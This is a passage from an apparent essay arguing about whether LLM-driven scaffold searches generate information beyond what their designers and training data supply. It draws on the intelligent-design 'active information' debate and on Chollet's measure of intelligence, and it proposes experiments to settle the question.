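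Dembski and Marks defend equal weighting with Bernoulli's principle that, without prior knowledge, we must treat all possibilities as equally likely. Häggström (2005), in an earlier version of the same paper, imagines testing 1,000 pairs of neighboring candidates, each pair far from all the others. The scores within each pair turn out to be almost identical, while scores in different pairs differ a lot. Anyone would expect the next pair of neighbors to have scores close to each other too. Someone who gives every table equal weight can't expect that, because under this assumption the 2,000 scores already seen carry no information about any other score. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from experience, which is a strong assumption and almost certainly false.

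The search-for-a-search argument has a similar weakness. The Panda's Thumb objects that its theorems average over "all sorts of crazy searches", including ones that make no use of scores or select for bad ones. Nobody who sets up a scaffold search would consider most of these, and ruling them out takes very little insight.

Felsenstein suggests in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) that clustering may follow from ordinary physics. Moving a pebble in a garden doesn't rearrange the trees and fences, because most things affect one another only weakly. Winston Ewert, a colleague of Dembski and Marks, objects that Darwinism alone can't account for a helpful pattern of scores and has to appeal to something further, such as laws or self-organization. The reply on The Panda's Thumb is that those laws may be the laws of physics. The origin of the laws of physics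 may be a real question, but it has no bearing on who deserves credit for a scaffold, because an engineer who relies on small changes having small effects is using a fact about software that the engineer didn't create.

### What the test results supply

In the example of the 20 design choices, a search can gain bits that its designer never had. Suppose each of the 16 choices that matter raises the score a little when it is right. The search starts from random settings, flips each choice in turn, and keeps a flip if the score goes up. After at most 21 test runs it has a good scaffold, so $q = 1$ and the active information is the full 16 bits.

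The same short program finds the right setting of those 16 choices, whichever of the 65,536 possibilities it is, so the program can't contain the answer. That information comes from the test results, which supply one bit for each choice that matters.

The designer did assume that the choices can be tested one at a time, and the search could fail if that is wrong, for example if two settings help only when combined. Real scores are also noisy, so the search would need many more runs in practice. But the assumption doesn't specify which settings are right, and it would work equally well for thousands of other tasks.

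The search-for-a-search theorem stops applying when a scaffold responds to test results. In the theorem, a search method is a fixed list of the places where it might end up. A program that responds to test results ends up in different places on different tasks, so its list depends on the task as well as on the program the designer chose.

Dembski and Marks's own accounting allows for this, because they count feedback as active information and compare it to the "warmer" and "colder" of a children's game. They even count repeated guessing. When success is rare, $Q$ blind tries add about $\log_2 Q$ bits. If the search with 15 bits tested 32 scaffolds, the number of tries alone would account for five of the bits. So a large figure for active information shows that a search did much better than one blind guess, but not that its designer knew much.

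Critics can still reasonably reply that somebody may have put the answer into the evaluator. Their best example is Richard Dawkins's "Weasel" program, which starts from random letters and arrives at a line from *Hamlet*. According to Felsenstein, random typing would need about $10^{40}$ tries, while one version of the program needs about 728, a difference of about 124 bits. But the programmer had typed the line into the program so that it could score the guesses, so the search returned only what a person had put in. Tests can come close to this when they reveal the right answer to a meta-agent, as detailed tests for software repairs sometimes do.

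A game or a physics simulator is different, because people can build one without knowing how to win. Its rules do imply the winning strategy, but the rules of chess also imply the best move in every position, and we still credit the player who finds it. If being implied by the setup were enough to rule out credit, nobody would deserve any for solving a puzzle or proving a theorem.

A participant in the forum thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* recalls an informal test of this point. Sal Cordova, a supporter of intelligent design, insisted that a genetic algorithm (a search that imitates mutation and selection) was only repeating what its programmer had put in, but he could not find the solution the algorithm had found. Although one anecdote settles little, it does show that a setup can imply an answer that a person doesn't know.

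### Ideas learned from human writing

No real scaffold search starts from random programs. A random string of characters almost never runs, while a language model's proposals often do, so the model must supply most of the information. For Meta Agent Search, El and colleagues found that taking the best-scoring of thirty separate proposals did about as well as any other approach they tried. Choosing the best of thirty can multiply the chance of success by at most thirty, so by a rough calculation the choice added just under five bits of information at most. The rest of the advantage over blind search came from the model's training, the seeds and the prompt.

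The second form of the objection concerns the model's training data. A meta-agent can propose retry loops because its model was trained on text that describes them. People had those ideas and wrote them down, so on this view people supplied the intelligence even if they put none of those ideas into the search setup.

This changes who gets the credit. The original objection was about engineers who built a scaffold for a particular task. The people who wrote the training text never saw the task, and most weren't writing about scaffolds.

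The usual reply is that human engineers also learn from others. The engineer who fixed the calendar program probably learned the retry loop from a colleague or a textbook, but still gets credit for the fix. If learning from others ruled out credit, neither the engineer nor the model would deserve any. The premise that models learn only from people is also a little out of date, because developers now train them partly by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. Some of a model's debugging skill may come from its own attempts.

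Critics can answer that engineers sometimes come up with ideas they haven't read anywhere, while models only reuse existing ones. For example, self-consistency did not appear in the literature on language models until researchers introduced it in 2022. Automated searches have mostly rediscovered designs like it.

I think this is the critics' best argument, but it sets a standard that most engineers don't meet either.

 

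Few engineers who build scaffolds invent a technique. If only new ideas count, an ordinary retry loop isn't the engineer's contribution, and the objection applies only to the few scaffolds that contain something original. Self-consistency has precedents too, since statisticians were combining independent estimates long before language models existed. Critics would have to say how much an idea must differ from its sources to count as new, and apply the same standard to people and models.

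### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would use a model whose training text ends before an idea appeared. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2022, give it tasks on which self-consistency helps, and see whether its search finds that method. Success would count heavily against the critics, but failure would be weaker evidence for them, because the training text would contain very little about language models and the model might design scaffolds badly for that reason alone. Researchers could also remove every document about one technique from a modern training set, though related documents could still reveal the idea.

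Another test would put models and engineers in an invented environment with rules that no text describes, where the methods in the literature work badly. Both groups would get the same reading material, feedback and number of attempts. Experts would then judge which ideas were new, without knowing whether a model or an engineer had produced them. If engineers regularly found methods that the models missed, the critics would be right about those models. If the models found as many new methods as the engineers, it would no longer matter much that their other ideas came from human writing.

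Existing experiments give only weak evidence on whether a search can return more than its designers put in. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* describes a test in which the search never adopted an unusual fix planted in an error message, but the models were small. GPT-5.6 Terra's program for comparing rotated symbols in an ARC-AGI-3 game applied a familiar idea to an unfamiliar problem, as most engineering does. The program supports the comparison with engineers, but it isn't the new idea that critics ask for.

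### Skill and the knowledge developers supply

François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a way to handle such disputes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet separates a system's skill at a task from its intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A chess program may therefore play superbly and still show mainly the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet's full formula is long, but the main idea is a ratio, averaged over a range of tasks:

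$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{difficulty of generalizing to the task}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The same final skill counts for more if the system started with less knowledge and needed less practice.

Chollet also distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a task. In a scaffold search, the meta-agent is the learning system, and the finished scaffold with its frozen model is the skill program. A benchmark score measures only the skill program. Judging the meta-agent also requires taking into account the seed, the supplied parts, the instructions and the practice runs. On Terminal-Bench, Meta-Harness only slightly improved on the strong human-made scaffold it started from, while GPT-6 Astra built high-scoring scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 with no design to start from. The tests differ, but the second result is much better evidence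 of an ability to design scaffolds.

A model's training also belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure, so the measure partly supports the second form of the objection. A model that adds a retry loop after reading about thousands of them has shown knowledge more than intelligence, and so has an engineer who does the same.

Chollet's hardest kind of test uses a task that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. To test a system that writes its own scaffold this way, people would have to fix the search setup before anyone involved had seen the task, then record how much practice the system needed to reach a given score. Of the seven cases, Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment comes closest, with no starting design and only two revisions. But its games were public, so they may have appeared in the models' training data.
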